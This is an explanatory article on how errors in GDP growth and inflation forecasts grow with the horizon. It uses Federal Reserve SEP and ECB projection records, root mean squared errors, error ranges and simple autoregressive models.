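# How forecast errors for GDP growth and inflation grow with the forecast horizon, and how unusual years change their estimated distribution

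## Forecast errors, horizons and error ranges

Economists in central banks, government offices and private firms forecast GDP growth and inflation. The forecast error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and a long record of past errors is the most direct evidence of how far a new forecast may miss. Errors tend to be larger when forecasts are made further ahead, so anyone using the record has to know how far ahead each forecast was made.

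Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Real GDP leaves out the effect of price changes, and economic growth usually means growth in real GDP. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, states growth as the percentage change from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next (Q4 over Q4). The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, compares the average for a year with the average for the previous year. The two conventions can give quite different numbers for the same year, so a forecast needs to be compared with an outcome measured on the same basis.

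Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises, and its measured value also depends on the price index used. In its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the Federal Reserve reaffirms its goal of 2 percent inflation, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Most private and government forecasters have used the consumer price index instead. The Federal Reserve therefore estimates the usual size of inflation errors from forecasts of consumer prices and applies this estimate to its projections of PCE inflation.

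Those projections come from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the body that sets US interest rates. Four times a year, the members of the Federal Reserve's Board and the presidents of its twelve regional banks each project growth, unemployment and inflation for the next few years. The Federal Reserve publishes the results in the Summary of Economic Projections (SEP), where the headline figure is the median, the middle value when the projections are ranked. Participants each assume the interest-rate path they consider appropriate, so the median is not quite a forecast of what will happen, though most readers treat it as one.

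*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) explains how the Federal Reserve turns past forecast errors into a measure of uncertainty. The measure draws on six regular sources of forecasts: the FOMC participants, the Federal Reserve Board's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the Administration, the Blue Chip consensus of private forecasters, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Reifschneider and Tulip found only small differences in average accuracy among them, so the Federal Reserve can treat the other forecasters' errors as a fair guide to the errors the FOMC is likely to make.

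### One outcome, twelve forecasts

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, in percentage points. If forecasters expect growth of 2.0 percent and the economy grows 2.5 percent, the error is +0.5, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The horizon is the time from when the forecast is made to the end of the period it covers. A real-time forecast is one that was actually issued at the time, using only the data then available. The restriction to real-time forecasts excludes models fitted today and run over past years, because their builders already know how those years turned out.

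Growth in 2024 is a good first example because the year was ordinary. Real GDP rose 2.5 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's June 2025 *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025). FOMC participants had forecast 2024 growth in every quarterly round from 2022 through 2024.

Federal Reserve policymakers began 2022 expecting growth of 2.0 percent in 2024, close to the 1.8 percent they regarded as normal in the longer run, and their median projection had barely changed by June (Federal Reserve, *Summary of Economic Projections*, 2022). The median fell to 1.6 percent in December 2022 (Federal Reserve, *Summary of Economic Projections*, 2023), 1.2 percent in March 2023 and a low of 1.1 percent in June 2023. In that June round, policymakers also expected unemployment to rise to 4.5 percent by the end of 2024, but it reached 4.2 percent. The median growth projection was still only 1.4 percent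 in December 2023. It rose to 2.1 percent by June 2024 (Federal Reserve, *Summary of Economic Projections*, 2024), dipped to 2.0 percent in September and finished at 2.5 percent in December (Federal Reserve, *Summary of Economic Projections*, 2025).

| Forecast issued | Horizon (nearest quarter) | Median forecast for 2024 growth (percent) | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 11 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
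| June 2022 | 10 | 1.9 | +0.6 |
| September 2022 | 9 | 1.7 | +0.8 |
| December 2022 | 8 | 1.6 | +0.9 |
| March 2023 | 7 | 1.2 | +1.3 |
| June 2023 | 6 | 1.1 | +1.4 |
| September 2023 | 5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| December 2023 | 4 | 1.4 | +1.1 |
| March 2024 | 3 | 2.1 | +0.4 |
| June 2024 | 2 | 2.1 | +0.4 |
| September 2024 | 1 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| December 2024 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The errors for 2024 growth did not shrink steadily as the forecast horizon shortened. The forecast missed by 0.5 percentage points at eleven quarters, 1.4 at six and 0.5 again at one. This does not mean that FOMC participants forecast better at eleven quarters than at six. In March 2022 they knew little about 2024 and forecast growth near the long-run rate, which happened to be close to the outcome. In June 2023 they knew more and expected a slowdown that did not happen.

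Nor do twelve errors amount to twelve separate pieces of evidence. All of them share one outcome, and when growth in 2024 came in strong it made every earlier forecast look low at once. (The outcome can move too, because statisticians revise GDP for years. The SEP listed growth in 2022 as 0.9 percent in June 2023, 0.7 percent in September 2024 and 1.3 percent in June 2025, so the size of an error depends partly on which data vintage supplies the outcome.)

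The twelve medians are fixed-event forecasts because they are all for growth in 2024, at horizons that shrink from eleven quarters to zero. They show how forecasters revise their predictions. Measuring the usual size of errors at a given horizon requires fixed-horizon forecasts, which keep the horizon constant while the period being forecast changes. Forecasting growth over the next four quarters, and repeating this every quarter, produces such a series directly.

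The December SEP forecasts for the following year provide a series of errors at a fixed horizon. In December 2022, the median forecast for GDP growth in 2023 was 0.5 percent, and the economy grew 3.2 percent, an error of +2.7 percentage points. In December 2023, the median for 2024 was 1.4 percent, and the error was +1.1 points. These two errors can be grouped together because both forecasts looked four quarters ahead. The December 2023 error of +1.1 and the March 2022 error of +0.5 both concern 2024, but they should not be grouped because the forecasts had different horizons.

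### From a pile of errors to one number

The usual summary of such a pile is the root mean squared error (RMSE). To compute it, square each error, average the squares, and take the square root:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Suppose a forecaster makes a one-year-ahead growth forecast in each of five years, and the errors are +0.5, −1.0, +1.0, −0.5 and +2.0 percentage points (invented numbers). The squared errors are 0.25, 1.00, 1.00, 0.25 and 4.00, and their average is 1.3. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of 1.3, or about 1.14 percentage points.

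Squaring the errors keeps misses in opposite directions from cancelling. The plain average of the five errors is only +0.4, which would make this forecaster look far more accurate than he is. Squaring also gives large errors extra weight. Ignoring signs, the average miss is exactly 1.0, but the RMSE is higher because the single error of 2.0 contributes 4.0 of the 6.5 in the sum of squares. One bad year can therefore dominate the result, which became a practical problem with the pandemic.

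The estimation window is the span of past years whose errors go into the calculation. The Federal Reserve uses the last 20 years and moves the window forward as new outcomes arrive. Its December 2024 ranges used errors from 2004 to 2023, and its June 2026 ranges used errors from 2006 to 2025. It computes an RMSE for each forecaster and averages the results. It also matches the season, using forecasts published in past winters for a December SEP and in past summers for a June SEP. This keeps the horizons comparable, since a June forecast of the current year is made with half the year remaining.

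For growth, the December 2024 calculation gave an RMSE of 0.8 points for 2024, 1.7 for 2025, 2.1 for 2026 and 2.3 for 2027. Plotted against the horizon, these RMSEs form a horizon curve. Growth for 2024 was still uncertain with two weeks of the year left because the fourth quarter was not over, and the first official estimate of its GDP would appear only after it ended.

### What an error range covers

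An error range is a forecast plus or minus the RMSE for its horizon. In December 2023, the median forecast for 2024 growth was 1.4 percent and the RMSE was 1.7, so the range was −0.3 to 3.1 percent. The outcome, 2.5 percent, was inside it. In December 2022, the median forecast for 2023 growth was 0.5 percent and the RMSE was 1.6, so the range was −1.1 to 2.1 percent. The outcome, 3.2 percent, was well above it.

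One such miss is not surprising. The Federal Reserve attaches a probability of about 70 percent to these ranges, so roughly three outcomes in ten should fall outside them. That probability applies to one year at a time, and the chance that growth stays inside its range in each of three successive years is lower.

The 70 percent comes from the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. About 68 percent of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its average, and the Federal Reserve rounds this to "about 70 percent". The standard deviation measures the spread of errors around their own average, while the RMSE measures their spread around zero. The two are linked by a simple identity:

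RMSE² = (average error)² + (standard deviation)²

When the average error is zero, the RMSE and the standard deviation are the same number, and the 68 percent carries over.

This reading assumes that forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. A moderate bias barely changes the 70 percent figure, but it misleads readers who assume that outcomes are equally likely to fall above and below the range. Suppose forecasts are too low on average by half a standard deviation. The RMSE rises to 1.12 standard deviations, and a range of one RMSE on either side of the forecast still contains about 68 percent of outcomes. However, about 27 percent of outcomes land above the range and only 5 percent below it.

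This interpretation also requires the errors to be roughly normally distributed. If nineteen of twenty errors are 0.5 in size and one is 6, the RMSE is 1.43, and a range of plus or minus 1.43 covers nineteen of the twenty outcomes, or 95 percent. That range is much wider than the ordinary years require but still far too narrow to include the extraordinary one.

The error range also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. If the standard deviation of errors doubled after the end of the estimation window, a range based on the old RMSE would contain only about 38 percent of outcomes. No calculation on past errors can rule this out in advance. The Federal Reserve says its 70 percent figure holds if uncertainty is similar to what forecasters faced in the past and the risks are "broadly balanced". It also asks FOMC participants to assess both conditions. In June 2023, 14 of 18 judged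 uncertainty about growth to be higher than over the previous 20 years. Ten thought the risks to growth were on the downside and one on the upside. Growth in 2024 then exceeded their median projection by 1.4 percentage points.

In 2017, before the largest errors in the modern record, Reifschneider and Tulip compared much the same assumptions with past forecast errors. They found the errors broadly consistent with unbiased forecasts, coverage of about 70 percent, and misses falling evenly on both sides. But they said their tests probably had little power, meaning they could easily have missed a real departure from these assumptions. Their estimates were also sensitive to the choice of sample period.

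An error range is easy to confuse with the spread of opinion among forecasters, which is usually much narrower. Forecasters use the same data and read each other's work, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. In June 2023, the participants' projections for 2024 growth ran from 0.5 to 2.2 percent. Growth turned out to be 2.5 percent, above every projection but within the error range of −0.8 to 3.0 percent.

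The FOMC has published assessments of its uncertainty since late 2007, and the ECB likewise uses past errors to draw ranges around its staff's projections. Both do this so that readers don't treat a single number as settled. In June 2026 the FOMC's median projection for growth in 2027 was 2.3 percent, with an error range of plus or minus 1.8 points. The range therefore ran from 0.5 percent, close to a standstill, to 4.1 percent, faster than any year since 2021. The median for inflation in 2027 was also 2.3 percent, with a range from 0.7 percent, well below the 2 percent goal, to 3.9 percent, nearly twice the goal.

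## Assembling a record of real-time errors

Assembling a list of forecast errors takes far longer than computing an RMSE from it, and some of the choices involved change the result more than most readers would guess. The method behind the SEP ranges is a good guide because Reifschneider and Tulip's *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* gives a reason for nearly every choice.

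### Whose forecasts

The FOMC's own forecasts provide only a limited record for estimating its likely errors. The Committee has published projections since 1979, but until late 2007 they reached at most a year and a half ahead, while the SEP now reaches 13 quarters. The Committee also changed its inflation measure from the GNP deflator to the CPI in 1989, to the PCE index in 2000, and to core PCE, which excludes food and energy, in 2005. Some of these indexes are harder to predict than others. Reifschneider and Tulip therefore exclude the FOMC's inflation forecasts and use its growth forecasts only from the first half of each year.

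The other five sources fill the gaps, though unevenly. For growth, the line-up at some of the horizons is as follows.

| Horizon (quarters) | Sources of growth errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fed staff, Administration, Blue Chip, Survey of Professional Forecasters |
| 3 | FOMC, Fed staff, Congressional Budget Office, Blue Chip, Survey of Professional Forecasters |
| 7 | Fed staff, Congressional Budget Office, Blue Chip |
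| 10 | Administration |
| 11 | Congressional Budget Office, Blue Chip |
| 12 | Administration |

The forecasters change completely between the ten- and eleven-quarter horizons, so a small bump there in the curve of errors by horizon may reflect the change in forecasters more than the economy.

Pooling forecasters' errors is only fair if the forecasters are about equally accurate. Reifschneider and Tulip checked this with an extension of the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard way to compare two forecasters. The original test takes two forecasts of the same thing, squares both errors each year, and subtracts one square from the other. If the forecasters are equally accurate, these differences should average close to zero, and the test gives the probability that chance alone would produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. The extended version compares several forecasters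 at once and allows for the overlap between errors in neighboring years.

Tests on errors for 1984 to 2015 compared forecasters' accuracy for each combination of variable, season and horizon. In almost 90 percent of the combinations, the differences were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and RMSEs typically differed by only one or two tenths of a percentage point. Many of the exceptions were forecasts of the current year, where the Fed staff did best. Much of their advantage probably comes from timing, because the staff usually finish their last forecast of the year in mid-December, after seeing the November labor market report, while the Survey of Professional Forecasters comes out in November.

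This doesn't prove equal skill, since a modest difference could easily go undetected in 32 years of data. Reifschneider and Tulip also cite older studies, by Romer and Romer (2000) and Sims (2002), which found that the Fed staff forecast much more accurately than others from the 1970s to the early 1990s, especially for inflation at short horizons. From 1996 to 2015, the staff still did better for some variables at some horizons, but not consistently or by much.

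Equal accuracy makes it reasonable to pool six forecasters, but it does not make them six times the evidence. The correlation between two forecasters' errors, on a comparable basis, typically ran from 0.85 to 0.98. They all missed the pickup in productivity in the late 1990s, and they all missed the financial crisis. The loss of information is easy to work out. If N forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the squared errors of any two have correlation r, then averaging across them gives the precision of

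N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

independent forecasters. For normal errors that average zero, r is the square of the correlation between the errors themselves, so it lies between 0.72 and 0.96 here. Six forecasters are then worth between 1.03 and 1.3 independent ones. Twenty years of six forecasters looks like 120 errors and carries the information of 21 to 26. (Even 120 is generous, because all six never line up at the same horizon.)

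Pooling provides forecasts at the long horizons and some protection against one forecaster's odd record. The Federal Reserve could also have averaged the six forecasts first and measured the error of the average, which tends to be smaller because individual mistakes partly cancel. With errors this highly correlated, the reduction would be between 1 and 6 percent if the six forecasts are equally accurate. Reifschneider and Tulip prefer to average the RMSEs, mainly because that is easier to explain.

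### Matching dates and definitions

The other forecasters do not follow the SEP's quarterly calendar, so Reifschneider and Tulip assign each forecast to the quarter in which the forecaster normally finishes it, which is sometimes earlier than the quarter of publication. The Administration's late-January forecast, for example, counts as a fourth-quarter forecast because it is published long after it is finished. This matters most near the end of the year, when the typical error for current-year growth drops from 1.26 percentage points in the third quarter to 0.88 in the fourth.

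Even slight differences in timing complicate a comparison of forecasts. *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2024) compares the inflation projections of staff at the ECB and the euro area's national central banks with those of Consensus Economics, a survey of private forecasters with a slightly later cut-off date. For inflation in the current quarter, the survey's RMSE was 16 percent lower over the whole sample, a gap that is not statistically significant. Up to 2019 the two were level, and four quarters ahead they were level throughout. The survey's slightly later information may have mattered more once inflation started to move quickly.

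A harder problem is that some forecasters report Q4-over-Q4 growth while others, like the ECB, report year-average growth, which is easier to predict. Year-average growth is roughly a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates, starting with the second quarter of the previous year, with weights of ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼. The first three of these quarters are already over when the year begins. Q4-over-Q4 growth is the sum of the growth rates in the year's own four quarters.

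Suppose a forecaster at the end of December knows the old year perfectly, and that errors for each coming quarter are independent and have a standard deviation of s. The Q4-over-Q4 error then has a standard deviation of 2s. For the year average it is

s × √(1 + 0.5625 + 0.25 + 0.0625) = 1.37s,

almost a third smaller, with no difference in skill. The real record has a similar gap. For third-quarter forecasts of the next year's growth, the Survey of Professional Forecasters had an RMSE of 1.58 on a year-average basis, against 1.89 to 2.07 for the forecasters who used Q4 over Q4. Anyone who mixed the two would draw the horizon curve too low wherever the year-average forecasts happened to fall.

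Reifschneider and Tulip leave year-average growth forecasts out for the current and next year. Further ahead they keep them, partly because so few others exist and partly because the difference matters less when every forecast is very uncertain. (The switch from CPI to PCE inflation does less harm. The Fed staff forecast both, and their CPI errors were only modestly larger.)

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 4th Quarter and Year 2020 (Advance Estimate)* (2021), which gave the first official figures for the year, put 2020 growth at −3.5 percent under the year-average convention and −2.5 percent under the Q4-over-Q4 convention. The year-average decline was larger because output collapsed in the spring but had recovered much of the loss by autumn. A forecast of −3.5 percent was therefore either right or a percentage point too low, depending on which rate the forecaster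 meant.

### Which outcome counts

Measuring a forecast error requires an outcome to compare with the forecast, and GDP has several published estimates to choose from. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the first about a month after the quarter ends, using incomplete data. It publishes a second and a third over the next two months, then keeps revising the figure for years. Figures for consumer prices and unemployment change little after publication, so the choice hardly matters for them.

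Early figures measure what the forecaster was trying to predict, which is a strong argument for using them. Statisticians change the definition of GDP from time to time. Before 1999, US GDP excluded business investment in software, so a forecaster in 1997 could not have been expected to include it. Chahad and colleagues use the second release for euro area inflation, which allows a little time for corrections but excludes later changes of method.

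Reifschneider and Tulip used early releases in the 2007 version of their work but later abandoned them, because complete source data for GDP take several years to arrive and the resulting revisions are much larger than the effect of changes in definition. They now take the latest published figures and remove the estimated effect of three changes: the inclusion of software, the later inclusion of other intangible investment, and the move to chain-weighting, which regularly updates the prices used to add different goods together. This comes closer to measuring how wrong forecasters were about the economy. The drawback is that a revision next year can change the error of a forecast made a decade ago.

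The choice makes a big difference for 2020. The median projection for that year's growth was −6.5 percent in June, according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Projections materials* (2020), and −3.7 percent in September, according to its *Table data for charts presented with Summary of Economic Projections* (2020). The first official figure, as above, was −2.5 percent, higher than even the highest participant's June projection of −4.2 percent. Later revisions raised it further, and the Federal Reserve listed 2020 growth as −1.1 percent in June 2024 and −1.0 percent in June 2025.

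| Forecast for 2020 growth (percent) | Error against first release (−2.5) | Error against June 2025 figure (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, made before the pandemic (illustrative) | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| −6.5, June 2020 median | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| −3.7, September 2020 median | +1.2 | +2.7 |

(There is no row for March because, as the Federal Reserve's *Compilation and Summary of Individual Economic Projections* (2020) records, participants submitted no projections that month.)

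The revision makes the mid-2020 forecasts look worse and the pre-pandemic forecast look better. Because the RMSE is calculated from squared errors, the September forecast's contribution to the sum rises from 1.4 to 7.3, while that of the illustrative pre-pandemic forecast falls from 20.3 to 9.0. The choice of data vintage therefore changes the shape of the horizon curve as well as its height. The Fed's adjustments for definitions would not narrow the gap, since all three concern changes that statisticians made before 2020.

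Both columns are valid. The first is fairer for judging forecasters against the figures they were trying to predict, and the second is better for showing how far the economy can end up from a forecast. A careful user cannot take some years from one column and the rest from the other.

### When the assumptions were wrong

Central bank staff often base their inflation forecasts on assumptions they did not produce themselves. ECB staff, for example, take the future path of oil prices from financial markets. If oil then costs far more than assumed, inflation will be higher than projected even if the staff's model of the economy is perfect.

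Chahad and colleagues separate that part of the error from the rest. They use elasticities, which say how much inflation changes when an assumption changes, taken from the forecasting models and estimated in real time:

adjusted error = error − elasticity × (actual value − assumed value)

In a hypothetical example, inflation is 1.5 percentage points above the projection, oil costs 40 percent more than assumed, and each 1 percent increase in the oil price adds 0.02 points to inflation. The higher oil price accounts for 0.8 points of the error, which leaves an adjusted error of +0.7 points.

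For inflation between 2012 and early 2024, removing errors in the oil price assumption cut the RMSE by more than 15 percent at most horizons. Removing errors in all the assumptions covered, including foreign demand and trading partners' export prices, cut it by 14 percent for the current quarter and by 40 percent eight quarters ahead. Errors in the exchange rate assumption made almost no difference. The calculation leaves out gas prices, which played a large part in the errors after the pandemic, so assumptions probably account for a larger share of the errors than these figures show.

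The adjustment is legitimate for explaining why a forecast went wrong, since it shows whether to work on the model or the assumptions. It also suits conditional forecasts, such as a forecast of inflation if oil stays at a given price. It is not legitimate for setting the width of an ordinary error range. Forecasters don't know what oil will cost in two years, so that uncertainty belongs in the range. If the ECB used the fully adjusted RMSE eight quarters ahead, its range would be 40 percent too narrow and, with normal errors, would contain about 45 percent of outcomes instead of 68 percent.

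The US forecasts also rest on policy assumptions. The Fed staff traditionally assume a neutral path for interest rates rather than guess what the FOMC will do. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that fiscal policy stays unchanged, and the Administration assumes that Congress will pass its proposals. Reifschneider and Tulip do not adjust for these assumptions, partly because the Fed staff's approach does not seem to have made their forecasts any less accurate.

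Forecasters also differ in what they project. FOMC participants project the most likely outcome, while the Congressional Budget Office projects the average of the possible outcomes. If growth has a 90 percent chance of being 2 percent and a 10 percent chance of being −3 percent, the most likely outcome is 2 percent and the average is 1.5 percent. A forecaster who correctly projects the most likely outcome every year will have an average error of −0.5 percentage points, which looks like bias. Reifschneider and Tulip do not correct for this either, and they do not know which kind of forecast the FOMC's older projections were.

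### How many years

The last choice is how far back to go. More years give a steadier estimate, provided the economy and the forecasters have not changed much. With n independent normal errors, the standard error of an RMSE is roughly the RMSE divided by √(2n), or about 22 percent of the RMSE with ten years of errors, 16 percent with twenty and 11 percent with forty. Errors at long horizons overlap from year to year, so the actual standard errors are larger.

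But the typical size of forecast errors has changed. Reifschneider and Tulip cite Tulip's earlier finding that the RMSE of the Fed staff's growth forecasts was about 40 percent smaller after 1984 than before. Suppose the RMSE was 1.0 for twenty years and 0.6 for the next twenty. An estimate from all forty years is √[(1.00 + 0.36)/2], or 0.82, which is 37 percent too high for current conditions. An estimate from only the last twenty years would be centered on the right number, with a standard error of 16 percent. The short window is clearly better in that case, but the long one is better if the RMSE hasn't changed, and nobody knows at the time whether it has.

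Rare events are a reason to use a longer window. A twenty-year window that contains the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 implies that such crises happen once every twenty years. If the true rate is lower, the estimate is too high, and it may well be too low once the crisis drops out of the window. The Fed staff's model-based ranges draw on shocks going back to the late 1960s. Using such a long period is easier to defend with a model that accounts for some of the changes since then, such as how the Fed sets interest rates.

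The Federal Reserve also has a practical reason for choosing twenty years. FOMC participants rate current uncertainty against a "usual" level that they need to be able to picture. Twenty years is a reasonable compromise between these considerations, but there is no statistical reason to prefer exactly twenty. Small changes in a window's length can reverse a finding. Chahad and colleagues found bias in ECB staff inflation projections at almost every horizon using moving eight-year windows, but none using ten-year windows.

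The window is defined by outcome years, so some of the forecasts were made before it begins. The Federal Reserve's June 2025 ranges are based on errors for outcomes from 2005 to 2024, so the oldest two-year-ahead error comes from a forecast made in the summer of 2003.

### Where to find the data

Much of this record is public. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters and publishes its past forecasts and error statistics. It also keeps a real-time data set with old vintages of GDP and other series, which anyone repeating the 2020 exercise for other years would need. The St. Louis Fed's ALFRED database also keeps old vintages of many US statistics. It holds past SEP projections too, as The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, March 2026* (2026) shows. The Congressional Budget Office and the Administration publish their forecasts as part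 of the federal budget process.

The Fed staff's forecasts, known as the Greenbook and since 2010 as the Tealbook, become public after about five years. The Federal Reserve's calculations include forecasts that are not yet public, so an outsider can come close to the latest SEP ranges but cannot reproduce them exactly.

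## Estimating how the error grows with the horizon

Errors in growth and inflation forecasts rise quickly over the first year of the horizon and slowly, or not at all, after that. Two factors cause the rise, and simple arithmetic is enough to estimate how much each contributes.

### Quarters that are still unknown

Q4-over-Q4 growth adds up the year's four quarterly growth rates. A forecaster in December already has estimates for the first three quarters and has to predict only the fourth. In September the forecaster has to predict two quarters, in June three, and in March all four.

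Suppose the surprise in each unknown quarter has a standard deviation of s and is unrelated to the surprises in the other quarters. The variance of a sum of independent terms (variance is the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of their variances. With k unknown quarters, then,

error variance = k × s², and RMSE = s × √k.

*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* lists the Fed's benchmark RMSEs for outcome years 1996 to 2015, and these allow a check. Projections of current-year growth made in the fourth quarter had an RMSE of 0.88 percentage points, which can stand in for s.

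| Projection made in | Unknown quarters | RMSE predicted by the square-root rule | Actual RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter | 1 | 0.88 (starting point) | 0.88 |
| Third quarter | 2 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Second quarter | 3 | 1.52 | 1.40 |
| First quarter | 4 | 1.76 | 1.62 |

The rule is almost exact for the third quarter and about 9 percent too high for the first two. Data revisions are a likely reason. Reifschneider and Tulip measure outcomes with late figures, so part of the 0.88 comes from revisions to quarters that had already ended when the forecaster wrote. That part is present whenever the forecast is made, and it does not multiply as more quarters become unknown. If revisions account for 0.4 points and each unknown quarter for 0.785, the four predictions are 0.88, 1.18, 1.42 and 1.62. (Both numbers come from fitting the top and bottom rows, so the match in those rows proves nothing.)

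This source of growth ends once all four quarters of the year are unknown. A March projection for the current year already has four unknown quarters, the same number as a December projection for the following year or a projection made two years earlier. The RMSE still rises from 1.62 at three quarters to 1.75 at four and 2.13 at seven, although the number of unknown quarters alone would make the curve flat from the three-quarter horizon onward.

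### Shocks that persist and then fade

The rest of the rise comes from what the forecaster knows about the current state of the economy, which becomes less useful the further ahead she looks. The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregression:

yₜ = μ + φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

Here y is the series, μ is its long-run average, and ε is a new shock each quarter with standard deviation σ. The persistence φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of any deviation from the average that remains in the next quarter.

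The best forecast one quarter ahead is μ + φ(yₜ − μ), and its error is just the next shock, εₜ₊₁. Two quarters ahead the error is εₜ₊₂ + φεₜ₊₁, because the first shock has partly faded by then. At h quarters there are h shocks, and the oldest has shrunk by a factor of φ to the power h − 1. The shocks are independent, so their variances add:

error variance = σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾) = σ²(1 − φ²ʰ) / (1 − φ²)

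As h grows, φ²ʰ shrinks toward zero and the error variance approaches σ²/(1 − φ²) without ever exceeding it. How soon it gets close depends only on φ, as the following calculation shows for shocks with σ = 1.

| Quarters ahead | RMSE, φ = 0.5 | Share of ceiling | RMSE, φ = 0.9 | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 87% | 1.00 | 44% |
| 2 | 1.12 | 97% | 1.35 | 59% |
| 4 | 1.15 | 100% | 1.73 | 75% |
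| 8 | 1.15 | 100% | 2.07 | 90% |
| 12 | 1.15 | 100% | 2.20 | 96% |
| 16 | 1.15 | 100% | 2.25 | 98% |

With persistence of 0.5, half of a shock has faded after one quarter, and forecasts a year ahead are almost as accurate as forecasts two quarters ahead. With persistence of 0.9, a shock takes more than six quarters to halve, so forecast errors keep growing for years. At φ = 1, shocks never fade, the formula reduces to hσ², and errors grow without limit, following the square-root rule at every horizon.

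Forecast errors for unemployment and interest rates take much longer to level out than those for GDP growth and inflation. In the Fed's record for 1996 to 2015, the RMSE for the unemployment rate was 0.13 in the current quarter, 0.80 at four quarters, 1.49 at eight and 1.90 at twelve. For the three-month Treasury bill rate, it was 0.11, 1.40, 1.94 and 2.41 at the same horizons.

### The published curves

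The Fed's benchmarks for growth and consumer price inflation, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Horizon (quarters) | GDP growth | Consumer prices | Horizon (quarters) | GDP growth | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 8 | 2.20 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 9 | 2.05 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 10 | 2.19 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 0.91 | 11 | 2.05 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 12 | 2.19 | 1.02 |
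| 5 | 1.96 | 1.05 | 13 | 2.10 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 2.06 | 1.04 | 14 | 2.15 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 2.13 | 1.06 | 15 | 2.03 | 1.07 |

Growth errors level off near 2 percentage points and inflation errors near 1. Inflation forecasts made almost four years ahead were about as accurate as those made five quarters ahead.

The ECB's record covers a more turbulent period, which includes the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022. Chahad and colleagues give RMSEs for inflation in each quarter from the second quarter of 2012 to the first quarter of 2024. Inflation here is the change in prices from the same quarter a year earlier. The last column of the table is a calculation that combines the two mechanisms, as explained below.

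| Horizon (quarters) | Euro area inflation | Excluding energy and food | Energy only | Inflation, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.92 | – |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 4.56 | 0.71 (starting point) |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.59 | 7.96 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.89 | 10.66 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 1.18 | 12.58 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 1.29 | 12.72 | 2.64 |
| 6 | 2.62 | 1.38 | 12.51 | 2.70 |
| 7 | 2.66 | 1.45 | 12.35 | 2.72 |
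| 8 | 2.66 | 1.49 | 12.23 | 2.73 |

The current quarter is nearly known when staff finish a projection, so the one-quarter horizon has one unknown quarter and the four-quarter horizon has four. Under the square-root rule, the RMSE would double from 0.71 to 1.42. It rose to 2.40 because euro area price surprises tended to be followed by others in the same direction.

Suppose instead that quarterly inflation follows the autoregression above with φ = 0.6. A shock of one point in a given quarter raises the annual rate by 1 point in that quarter. A quarter later 0.6 of it is still there, and the annual rate is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points higher. The effect goes on to 1.96 and 2.18 points, and then falls, to 1.31 and 0.78, as the earliest quarters drop out of the annual comparison. The error four quarters ahead contains four such shocks at different stages:

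0.71 × √(1² + 1.6² + 1.96² + 2.18²) = 2.47

The calculated curve stays within 0.1 points of the actual one at every horizon. This shows that unknown quarters and fading shocks are enough to produce a curve that rises steeply for a year and is then nearly flat. It doesn't establish that euro area inflation follows such a simple process, because φ = 0.6 was chosen to fit.

### The ceiling

In the autoregression, the limit σ²/(1 − φ²) is also the variance of the series itself. This holds much more generally. If a forecaster uses her information well, her errors are uncorrelated with her forecasts, since otherwise she could use the correlation to improve them. An outcome is the forecast plus the error, so

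variance of outcomes = variance of forecasts + variance of errors.

The error variance can equal the variance of the series but cannot exceed it. It reaches this limit when the forecaster knows nothing about the target year except the long-run average, so the forecasts stop varying. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, use this limit to define an informative forecast as one whose error variance is below the variance of the series.

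The level at which the forecast error stops growing therefore differs between series. At eight quarters, the RMSE for euro area energy inflation is eight times that for inflation excluding energy and food. When Chahad and colleagues adjust the errors for each series' volatility, they get 1.23 for energy inflation and 1.46 for inflation excluding energy and food, so energy prices are not especially hard to forecast given how much they move.

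From 1996 to 2015, the standard deviation of Q4-over-Q4 GDP growth was 1.8 points and that of consumer price inflation was 1.0. The Fed's RMSEs rise above these figures at a horizon of five quarters, and the RMSE for growth stays about 0.3 points above at longer horizons. Always predicting the period's average growth would have been more accurate than these forecasts at any horizon beyond a year.

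Nobody knew that average in advance, but this explains only a little of the gap. If the true average were constant, estimating it from twenty earlier independent years would raise the 1.8 to about 1.84. Reifschneider and Tulip also point out that Tulip's earlier work, which used only averages available before each forecast, gave similar results.

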